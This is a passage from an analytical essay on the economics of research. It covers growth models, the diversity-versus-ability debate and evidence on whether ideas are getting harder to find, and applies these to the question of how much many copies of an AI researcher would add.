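| 1,000 | 3.9 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7 | 22% |

Exact copies of the exceptional person stay at 3.7, whether there is one or a million. A thousand people chosen at random have a 62 per cent chance of including somebody at least that good, and ten thousand almost certainly do.

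This supports the critic, and also Phelps's worry about losing Mozart, but only up to a point. New people bring new outliers, which exact copies cannot, but with this ability spread, hiring them is an expensive way to find better researchers. A laboratory that grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 pays ten times the wages to get a best researcher who is 30 per cent better than its previous best.

The result depends heavily on how common extremely high values are. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, which has a much thicker upper tail, each tenfold increase in draws would multiply the best value by 3.16, however large the group already was.

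### Ideas as draws from a distribution

Economists have built growth models on the same arithmetic, with ideas in place of people. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997), researchers sample possible production techniques from probability distributions, and the best technique found so far for each good forms the technological frontier. If the distribution of undiscovered techniques does not improve, finding improvements at the same rate takes a growing number of researchers. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), used the model to explain why American domestic patents stayed roughly flat for three decades while the number of scientists and engineers in industry grew.

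After K independent draws, the next draw has about a 1/K chance of setting a record, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a more precise version that holds for practically any continuous distribution. In a field that has tried 1,000 ideas, the chance that the next will beat them all is roughly 1 in 1,000, falling to about one in a million after a million ideas.

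How much a record improves on the previous best does depend on the distribution. Kortum needed a Pareto tail, in which the chance that an idea is better than x is x^(−β). The quality of the best of K ideas then grows in proportion to K^(1/β). If each of L researchers makes one draw a year, the growth rate of the best idea's quality, A, is proportional to L/A^β.

This is the idea production function with λ = 1, because the draws are independent and a thousand researchers make a thousand separate attempts. Its β, which measures idea difficulty, is the exponent of the Pareto tail, so the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster when excellent ideas are rarer.

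How much copies help therefore depends heavily on how many different attempts they make. Suppose a model is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 ideas for a given problem. If each copy proposes one idea, a hundred copies will produce about 95 different ideas, a thousand will produce about 632, and ten thousand will produce all 1,000. The first hundred copies behave almost like independent researchers, which fits the critic's concession about a few Avas. After ten thousand, more copies add nothing until something changes what the model can propose.

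Jones adds another reason why different backgrounds matter. In his model, an idea is a recipe that combines existing ingredients, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. Two researchers who know the same 10 ingredients can consider 1,024 recipes between them, while two who each know a different 10 and can pool them can consider 1,048,576.

Most of those recipes are worthless. Jones repeats a remark, attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. There are so many recipes that there aren't enough researchers to evaluate them, so copies could be very useful even if they all had the same knowledge, provided that somebody gave each of them a different part of the list. An AI model trained on the literature of every field also covers far more ingredients than any single person knows, and possibly more than a whole department does, although a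 second copy of the model adds none.

Combining ingredients also changes what growth requires. When ideas come from a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, an exponentially growing number of draws is not enough for steady exponential growth in the best idea. Jones shows that exponential growth in the number of ingredients is enough, because the number of recipes then grows far faster. His model predicts a rising flow of valuable new ideas, while Kortum's predicts a constant one. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased in number, which favours his model. These counts are weaker evidence than the mathematics because they also depend on what people choose to patent or publish.

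### Same ability, different ideas

Differences in ability are separate from differences in approach, although "diversity" often refers to both. Two equally good mathematicians can approach a problem differently, one with geometry and the other with algebra. Exact copies have the same ability but can still produce different ideas.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, distinguish three sources of difference among AI systems:

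- Chance. A language model produces text by sampling from a list of likely continuations, so two copies with the same instructions can give different answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely continuations more common, increases the variety.
- Perspective. Copies can receive different instructions, documents or roles. A model told to analyse a social crisis as an economist will concentrate on incentives, and one told to do so as a political theorist will concentrate on power.
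- Constitution. The underlying models can differ in their training data or design. Singer and Garzino Demo expect their mistakes to be much less correlated than those of copies with different instructions.

Suppose an idea's quality is the researcher's ability multiplied by luck, and luck varies as much as ability does in the lognormal example. The varied people have independent luck, but copies of the exceptional person may share some or all of theirs because they are drawn to the same ideas. The table gives the typical quality of the best idea, with any shared luck set at its median.

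| Number of researchers | Varied people | Copies with independent luck | Copies that share half the variation in luck | Copies that share all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.8 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 3.7 |

When each copy's luck is independent, the copies easily outperform the varied people, even though only the best idea counts, because all the copies have high ability and chance still makes some of their ideas unusually good. They do much worse than the varied people if they share all their luck. Between these extremes, the result depends on the size of the group. A thousand copies do at least as well as a thousand varied people if the copies share no more than 80 per cent of the variation in luck. The limit falls to 64 per cent for groups of ten thousand and 40 per cent for groups of a million.

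So the critic's objection becomes stronger as the number of copies rises. A laboratory might find that a few hundred copies work very well and wrongly conclude that a million would too. The example overstates the advantage of varied people, since human researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions. But if luck varied less than ability, varied people would do better than the table suggests. Experiments are needed to measure how much real AI agents overlap.

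### A theorem about diverse groups

The best-known mathematical argument for variety comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver starts from one solution, uses a fixed rule to find better ones, and stops when the rule finds no improvement. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, so the group stops only when none of its members can find an improvement.

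A small example shows why variety helps. Four engine designs have efficiencies of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Alice can improve either of the two worst designs to 30, but not beyond. Bob can only turn 30 into 40. Averaged over all four starting points, Alice ends at 32.5 and Bob at 27.5. Two Alices still average 32.5, because the second gets stuck where the first did, while Alice and Bob together always reach 40.

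Hong and Page's theorem generalises this under four main assumptions. Every solver finds a solution at least as good as its starting point. No solver always finds the best solution. For every solution short of the best, at least one solver can improve on it. One solver is better on average than all the others. If a manager draws enough solvers at random from such a population, the group will contain every kind and will always find the best solution. If the manager draws a much larger number and keeps only the top performers, a large enough draw will produce a group made up entirely of copies of the solver that is best on average, and this group will sometimes miss the best solution.

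They also simulated solvers searching for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tried them in turn, moving when a step led to a higher value and stopping when none did. In one typical run, the best ten solvers averaged 87.1 when working alone and ten random ones averaged 85.6. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best reached 92.56 on average and random groups reached 94.53. When steps of up to 20 were allowed, the random groups' lead grew to about 2.6 points.

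Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". In a 2014 critique, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson argues that neither the theorem nor the simulation supports the slogan. The theorem as published is false because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions have equal value. With that assumption added, the theorem is trivial, because its other assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed and that copies of a single solver, however many, sometimes fail.

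Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly include all six solvers. The best fifty of 10,000 throws are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver. To apply this to hiring, a manager would need large numbers of clones of every job applicant. Thompson notes that algorithms can duplicate each other exactly, so ten copies of one told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do.

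Thompson finds the theorem's unlimited clones absurd, which is a good objection to using the theorem for human hiring. But an AI laboratory does have unlimited clones, so the theorem's comparison between copies of one solver and a mixture of solvers fits AI researchers better than it fits people.

This still does not show that a mixture of AI models will do better than copies of one model. The proof assumes that several copies achieve exactly what one does, a condition that Thompson calls artificial because it rules out any intelligent division of work. Copies of a language model answer differently by chance, and a manager can assign each of them a different part of the problem. Thompson also points out that the best method in the simulation is to check every point. Ten identical copies that each checked a different 200-point arc of the circle would find the highest value every time. Real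 research problems usually have far too many possible solutions to check, so dividing them up helps, but good search methods are still needed.

Thompson also repeated the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so diversity in that sense cannot be the whole explanation. Thompson credits randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. The result also depends on the random landscape, where a point's value gives no information about its neighbours, so skill helps little. On smoother landscapes, with the other settings unchanged, groups of the best performers do better, though diverse groups can do better again when the pool of search rules is larger. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also replicated the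 models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

### Shared blind spots

Singer and Garzino Demo cite Hong and Page's theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on difficult problems. After Thompson's critique, the theorem does not support so strong a claim. But they also make an argument that does not depend on it.

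For decades doctors debated whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial hypothesis almost stopped. A few dissenters kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the correct hypothesis might have disappeared if every researcher had weighed the early evidence the same way.

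Copies are especially prone to this problem. A laboratory could ask some of them to criticise the others, but Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that this is enough. If a model's training data lacked information about some chemical interaction, the critics would generally lack it too. Singer and Garzino Demo make a similar point about "mixture of experts" models, which route each piece of text to different parts of one network. The parts learn together from the same data, so they do not make independent mistakes.

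Suppose that a reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors in a paper. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent together miss 0.1 per cent. If the reviewers all miss the same errors, they still miss 10 per cent, however many of them there are. More copies would therefore help only with errors that each copy misses by chance.

Singer and Garzino Demo are less clear about how far different instructions can help. They write that a team with varied perspectives can gain the benefits of diversity from a single underlying model, but they also say that having a single model play devil's advocate is insufficient. Both claims can be true if instructions change which knowledge a model uses but cannot add what it never learned. Instructions might then be enough for a problem that needs economics and political theory, but not for one that needs the missing chemistry.

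How the group is organised also matters. Singer and Garzino Demo recommend partly separate groups, with some pursuing unlikely hypotheses and others cautiously checking results. A single cautious manager in charge of all of them might stop the unlikely projects too early. This advice applies even to exact copies, because copies that do not see one another's early results cannot all be misled by the same one.

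### How many originals to copy

A laboratory that can copy researchers can copy several different ones. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers. According to a review in the magazine Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects that only a few hundred to a thousand people would ever be scanned, most of them among the most productive on Earth. Each would become a clan of perhaps billions or trillions of copies. Hanson thinks that a thousand originals would supply all the variety the economy needed.

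In Hanson's account, employers usually copy whole teams. This keeps the members' working relationships and the differences between them that have already proved useful. But a hundred copies of one team would still share that team's blind spots.

Variety of this kind may sacrifice little output, because the very best are often only slightly better than the next best. In the blog post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates that the top em worker's edge would make up for about two extra minutes of leisure per working hour. Hanson calls this an underestimate, partly because real distributions tend to have thicker tails than the bell curve used in the estimate. If incomes were spaced like the fortunes of the five richest people, each about 10 per cent richer than the next, the figure would be about six minutes.

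The lognormal example leads to a similar conclusion. In a pool of 10,000 people, the best researcher produces about 5.0 times as much as the median, and the ten best average about 4.2 times as much. A laboratory with room for 1,000 copies could run 100 copies of each of the ten instead of 1,000 of the best one. It would give up about a sixth of its total output to have ten different researchers, which would often be worthwhile if their blind spots differed.

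AI developers cannot choose from a population of ready-made minds in the same way. Trammell writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. But neural networks are easier to alter than brains, and Trammell expects fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and continual learning (in which a model keeps learning as it works) to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams of the same size.

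This is a prediction about what developers could do, and doing it would have drawbacks that the Ava example leaves out. A more varied team would lose some of the shared knowledge that makes copies easy to coordinate. Fine-tuning takes comparatively little computing power, but it starts from the same base model and may leave many of the original gaps in place. Training ten models from scratch on different data would make them differ more, but on a fixed budget each would get only a tenth of the computing power, and all ten might be weaker than the single model they replaced.

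## What a century of research data shows

The models' results depend heavily on β, the difficulty of finding new ideas, which has to be estimated from data. The best-known attempt to measure it is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which covers the American economy since the 1930s, along with computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. In almost all of these areas, research effort had risen steeply while growth had stayed level or slowed. The detailed figures here, including the values of β, come from the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

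### Counting researchers by what they cost

Research productivity is the growth rate of an outcome divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. In Romer's model it never changes, and Bloom and colleagues tested that prediction.

For many fields, the available data cover research spending, not headcount. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. In 1976 that income was about $20,500, so a firm that spent $20.5 million on research that year counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employed only 600 people and spent the rest on equipment.

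Dividing research spending by wages rather than by consumer prices keeps rising pay from looking like falling research productivity. If the same 1,000 researchers produce 2 per cent growth every year, as Romer's model allows, wages rise with productivity and the cost of employing those researchers doubles about every 35 years. Spending adjusted only for consumer prices would also double, making research look less productive even though growth and the number of researchers had stayed the same. Dividing by the wage gives 1,000 researchers every year. It also roughly adjusts for falling researcher quality, since less able people tend to earn less and so count for less.

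The main results assume λ = 1, which means researchers do not duplicate each other's work. A lower λ makes the decline in research productivity smaller. If research effort rises 18-fold, effective effort rises only 8.7-fold with λ = 0.75 and 4.2-fold with λ = 0.5. Productivity still falls in both cases as long as growth does not speed up.

### From the whole economy to a computer chip

For the whole economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain. Since the 1930s, effective research has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effective research, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that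 often to keep growth steady.

The economists who argued that a growing population spreads its researchers over more products could be right, in which case research on each product could be as productive as ever. National totals cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products, starting with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

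That pace is equivalent to steady growth of 35 per cent a year, and Bloom and colleagues treat it as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Since growth had not changed, research productivity had fallen 18-fold over 43 years. The yearly rate is:

ln(18) / 43 = 0.067

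The 18-fold increase is equivalent to growth of 6.7 per cent a year with continuous compounding. The published figure is 6.8 per cent because the unrounded increase is slightly larger. At that rate, research productivity halves every ten years.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. Semiconductors made up 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent by 2010, so much of its later research probably had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, they found an 8-fold increase, or 4.8 per cent a year, while a broader measure gave a 26-fold increase.

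For crops, the outcome is yield per acre on American farms, which grew by about 1.5 per cent a year. The lower figures for research effort in the table include work on pesticides and other crop protection, while the higher ones cover only work on seeds.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in medicine differently, because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than by a steady percentage. They counted the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease. They had no good record of spending by disease, so they measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials.

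| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5.3 to 23 | 12 to 52 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.3 to 23 | 5.8 to 19 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2.0 to 6.1 | 3.8 to 12 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7 to 11 | 0.6 (a rise) to 3.8 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
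| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | – |
| Firms' sales | three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 1.1 |

Cotton is the one exception, and only on the broader measure. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then much less productive, so a field can evidently get easier before it gets harder. In 1985 each clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. The result for all cancers also depends on the measure of effort, since research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 when Bloom and colleagues counted all publications instead of trials.

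The last row covers 469 listed American firms. They are more representative than the examples of four crops and a chip, but sales growth is a loose measure of new ideas. The main sample also leaves out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those cases and set their growth at 1 per cent, research productivity still fell by a factor of 7.9. Fewer than 5 per cent of firms had roughly constant research productivity. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found a similar decline.

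### Fast-falling productivity with a low β

Chips have the lowest β in the table apart from the odd result for cotton, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's did. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the outcome. For chips that is 7%/35%, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5%/1.5%, or 3.4.

With β = 0.2, each doubling of chip density raises the research effort needed for the next one by about 15 per cent. Over the industry's 21 doublings in 43 years, that compounds to a roughly 18-fold increase. With β = 3.4, a single doubling of TFP raises the research needed to maintain the same growth rate more than tenfold, but this has happened slowly because TFP takes nearly half a century to double.

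Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip firms kept expanding their research because demand for better chips grew so quickly. If so, ideas became harder to find partly because the firms were doing more research, which used up the easy ideas faster.

With λ = 1, the ratio r = λ/β is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1, so the method would give very different forecasts for automated research depending on which field AI software resembles. Neither value applies to software itself, because there A has to measure how many AI researchers the hardware can run. Economists have therefore applied the method to AI software directly.

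### What one more researcher adds

Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls. Chip density grew at the same rate for over four decades because research effort rose as fast as the difficulty of improving chips. Growth slows only if effort stops rising fast enough, which Bloom and colleagues think may have contributed to the recent slowdown in productivity growth.

The figures are also averages over time, so they don't show what a chip company would gain by hiring one more engineer today. If the whole industry had doubled its research staff for 2014 alone, progress that year would have been twice as fast if λ is 1, 41 per cent faster if λ is 0.5, and 15 per cent faster if λ is 0.2. The record fits all three values equally well, with β at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 respectively, because data from steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β.

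This is a serious limitation for predicting the effect of a sudden wave of AI researchers. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and shortages of talent to matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. An 18-fold increase spread over 43 years may therefore be a poor guide to an 18-fold increase in one year.

Research productivity can also fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have moved towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without improving their products much. Such research would raise spending without raising growth.

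The case against the rival growth models also has a gap. Research could be getting less productive within every existing product line while the search for new lines stays as productive as ever, provided the number of people searching for new lines never grows. Bloom and colleagues concede this is possible, but see no reason why a growing population would keep that number constant.

### Percentages and absolute gains

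All this measures progress by percentage growth. As soon as the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong responded in a short blog post, *Should-Read* (DeLong 2017). He agreed that progress was getting harder by this measure but asked "why should that be the benchmark?" He added that innovations naturally do less for people's well-being as people get richer, and ended undecided.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculated how much measured research productivity depends on the definition of an idea. In 2014 the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times as fast, in absolute terms, as in 1971. The same data show that researchers became 64,000 times more productive over that period if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage.

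Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of inconsistency. Life expectancy and crop yields both rise in a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues measured gains in life expectancy in years and gains in crop yields in percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit to match the historical trend makes the output of ideas constant by definition. Any increase in the number of researchers then has to appear as a fall in their productivity.

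In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because rising living standards depend on exponential growth. They argue that if a field grows only linearly while its research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth in that field is certainly getting harder to achieve.

The strength of the objection depends on β. It is strongest for chips, the most famous example, where β is 0.2. When β is below 1, absolute gains per researcher still rise, so measuring absolute gains reverses the result. The objection is much weaker for most of the other examples, including corn, soybeans, wheat and the whole economy, where β is above 1 and a researcher's contribution shrinks on both measures.

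The unit also makes no difference to a forecast, as long as the forecaster uses it consistently. Either unit gives the same answer for how many researchers the next doubling of chip density will take. DeLong and Guzey et al. make a good case against the word "harder", but neither shows that a fixed number of researchers can keep exponential growth going. Guzey et al. say nobody knows whether ideas are getting harder to find, but they quote a 2018 interview in which Romer agreed with Jones that some kind of diminishing returns must be at work.

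### Can mismeasurement explain the decline?

Guzey and colleagues also object to TFP as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Free services such as Wikipedia and internet search hardly appear in the statistics.

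These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure for the economy, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it. Effort rose 23-fold, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, growth would have had to rise 23-fold too, from 1.5 per cent a year to about 35 per cent. Guzey and colleagues ask readers whether they would rather earn $200,000 without the internet or $100,000 with it. If everyone would choose the internet, and its arrival was therefore worth a doubling of income over 30 years, that would add only about 2.3 percentage points to yearly growth.

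An error of that size would still change β a lot. If growth had been 3.8 per cent a year throughout, with the same rise in research effort, β would be about 1.1 instead of 3.4. The economy-wide estimate is therefore much better evidence that β is above zero than that it has any particular value.

Guzey and colleagues try to explain away the 18-fold rise for chips. They start from the 8-fold figure, which covers only semiconductor research, and suppose that half of this research went into other uses, such as sensors and solar cells. That leaves a factor of 4. Next they suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and so produced a quarter as many ideas, which removes the increase. Finally, they suppose that ageing firms made research twice as difficult. With that assumption, the same progress now seems to need half as many researchers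 as in 1971.

Only the 8-fold figure rests on the firms' own research records, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. They argue that large adjustments multiply quickly. The adjustment for ability is somewhat reasonable, because wages may not reflect talent well. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 per cent more than the average graduate. The adjustment for ageing firms supports their case less. If bureaucracy makes researchers less productive, the firms still need more of them, although better management might fix this.

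### Higher returns for the firms that pay

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that American companies spent more and more on research. If research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as the data on listed firms suggest, managers should have noticed and cut their budgets. The paper uses confidential Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a firm's output rises when its accumulated research rises and its other inputs stay constant.

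This elasticity rose substantially. The return on an extra dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled, whether Ando and colleagues assumed that research loses 10 or 30 per cent of its value each year. They conclude that research has become better at finding ideas that raise a firm's productivity.

The paper proposes faster obsolescence as the reason the economy did not speed up. A firm should keep investing in research until the return just covers the interest on the money and the yearly loss in the value of its knowledge, which is obsolescence. With interest at 5 per cent and obsolescence at 15 per cent, the required return is 20 per cent. If returns double to 40 per cent while interest stays the same, obsolescence must have risen to 35 per cent, and the typical innovation loses half its value in about 1.6 years instead of more than four. Actual interest rates and after-tax research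 costs fell over the period, so the implied rise in obsolescence is even larger.

Ando and colleagues found separate evidence for this in how firms react to their rivals' research spending. They cite Nokia, which abandoned its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones, so the research behind them was useful only briefly. In a later abstract, they state that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of useful research and so reduces its contribution to productivity.

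Ando and colleagues argue that ideas are not getting harder to find, at least for manufacturers, and that the shortfall in growth arises after the invention stage. But a high return to the firm doesn't have to mean a high return to the economy. They measure output by revenue, and a firm that takes customers from a rival gains revenue even if its product is only slightly better.

Another, simpler answer to the puzzle about managers is that ideas are nonrival, so a larger firm gains more from the same percentage improvement. An idea that cuts costs by 1 per cent saves $1 million a year at a firm with costs of $100 million, and $10 million at a firm ten times as large. The larger firm can afford ten times as many researchers for the same 1 per cent. Rising elasticities are also compatible with falling research productivity. If a firm's accumulated research grows tenfold and the elasticity doubles,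 the percentage gain in productivity from one more unit of research falls to a fifth of what it was. Research can become more profitable while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, continues to fall.

### More patents but not more growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first version 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues separately examine how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth an idea produces, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. They use patents to measure ideas and match them to all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

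They test four possible meanings of "ideas are getting harder to find":

- Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, should have fallen. They rose across the whole set of firms. They did fall among listed firms, the group that many earlier studies relied on, but the number of heavily cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar rose even there. (A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.)
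- Extra research should bring in fewer extra patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending obtained about 20 per cent more patents. By the 2010s it obtained about 39 per cent more.
- Firms should patent less over time for the same research input. Only two of 18 statistical tests found a significant long-run decline.
- Patents should have less to do with growth. A firm's sales per worker still rise with its stock of patents, and the link was strongest in the most recent years.

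The part of firms' growth that their own patents do not predict did weaken, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. They therefore argue that the problem lies in how inventions lead to economic growth, and that ideas are not getting harder to find.

Fort and colleagues' second test comes closer than anything in Bloom and colleagues' work to measuring what extra research adds at a given time. Even the recent figure shows strong diminishing returns, since ten times the spending goes with only about three times as many patents. The test follows single firms, so it does not estimate λ for a whole field, and Fort and colleagues do not claim that the extra spending caused all of the extra patents.

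The conflict with Bloom and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest. In Romer's model, where β is zero, the number of new ideas per researcher rises in proportion to the existing stock. If the stock triples while each researcher's yearly output of ideas rises by only 50 per cent, the same research effort makes the stock grow half as fast in percentage terms. With λ = 1, that corresponds to β = 0.63. Rising patents per researcher are therefore evidence that β is below 1 when A is a count of patents, but not that β is zero.

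A β of 0.63 for patents could describe the same history as the 3.4 for TFP, because β depends on how A is measured. If a 1 per cent rise in the stock of patents raised TFP by about 0.2 per cent, a β of 0.63 for patents would be equivalent to roughly 3.2 for TFP. Fort and colleagues reject the assumption that ideas and output grow one for one, so this kind of conversion is consistent with their argument. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy also finds considerable agreement about what the data show, despite heated debate over what to call it.

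Patents have their own weaknesses as a measure. Firms keep many inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. The kinds of firm that patent have also changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent to 12 per cent, so comparing the 1970s with the 2010s largely means comparing machinery and chemicals with software and services.

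A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk builds on the first version of the paper by Fort and colleagues to argue more broadly that research can succeed without raising productivity. If farmers didn't buy a better seed, perhaps because they had not heard of it or considered it risky, yields would stagnate even though the plant breeders had succeeded. The essay blames markets that no longer reward the best firms. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the loss of competition to lagging firms that no longer catch up with the leaders.

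This explanation works best for TFP and crop yields, which both depend on how widely people adopt an invention. It does little to explain chips, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on how many customers buy it. New drugs are also hard to explain this way, because Bloom and colleagues count approvals by American regulators, which come before any patient buys the drug. They also count drugs rather than percentages, so the choice of unit is less of a problem. The number of approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. Stricter safety rules may account for part of the decline.

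If Asterisk is right about the wider economy, many new AI researchers could produce many inventions with little effect on living standards for some time. The obstacle would be much smaller inside an AI laboratory, which can use a better training method in its next model without selling it to anyone.

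## Evidence from who becomes a researcher and from sudden changes in numbers

Output per researcher can fall because ideas have become harder to find or because the average researcher has become less able. Guzey and colleagues had to assume how far the ability of chip researchers had fallen. Economists have since estimated the change in ability for the whole American research workforce, using data on who goes to college, who goes into research and how much they earn. Others have studied what happened when political events suddenly added scientists to a field or removed them.

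### How expansion can lower average ability

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, start from the economist A. D. Roy's 1951 idea that people differ in how good they are at different jobs, and each person picks the job with the greatest reward. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, everyone has a general ability that benefits them only if they have a degree, plus separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. People go to college if they expect the gain to exceed the cost. Graduates then choose research if its pay and other attractions outweigh those of another career.

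When a degree becomes more worthwhile, people who would once have stayed out of college now go, and some of them become researchers. The effect on researchers' average ability depends on how able these newcomers are. If five researchers with an average ability of 70 join ten with an average of 100, the overall average falls to 90, even though nobody has become a worse researcher.

This dilution differs from overlap between researchers (λ below 1), although both make output rise more slowly than headcount. In the model, average ability depends on the share of the labour force that does research, while overlap depends on the number of researchers. If the population doubles and the share stays the same, average ability doesn't change. Ekerdt and Wu call the dilution transitional because it ends when the share stops rising.

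### What the earnings of career-changers show

Ekerdt and Wu's main source is the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks Americans what they mostly do at work. They count graduates in science, engineering and related jobs as researchers if their main activity is research or development. They use census data to extend the series back to 1960.

To compare marginal researchers with average ones, they look at people who change careers, assuming that these people were close to indifferent between research and other work. They followed 25,621 graduates from 2010 to 2013 and 36,889 from 2013 to 2015. People who left research had been earning about 8 per cent less than the researchers who stayed. People who moved into research had been earning about 20 per cent more than the graduates who stayed in other work. Marginal researchers therefore seem to be below average among researchers, though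 above average among graduates.

This comparison covers only people who already have degrees, and most of the dilution happened earlier, when people entered college. Ekerdt and Wu measure it using the spread of earnings. A group that takes in people of lower ability becomes more varied, so the more the spread grows, the larger the likely ability gap between old and new members. Between 1960 and 2017, the variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 among researchers and by 0.24 among other graduates.

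| United States | 1960 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates as a share of the labour force | 10.5% | 37.0% |
| Researchers as a share of graduates | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Researchers as a share of the labour force | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Researchers' average general ability (1960 = 100) | 100 | 49 |
| Researchers' average research-specific ability (1960 = 100) | 100 | 104 |
| Researchers' average ability overall (1960 = 100) | 100 | 51 |

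The result is a 49 per cent fall in average ability. The two rows above the last one split this fall into its parts, using the ability distribution that Ekerdt and Wu estimate. In that distribution, the top 10.5 per cent of people have about twice the average general ability of the top 37 per cent. Research took a shrinking share of graduates, so it became slightly more selective among them, and this small gain offsets part of the loss.

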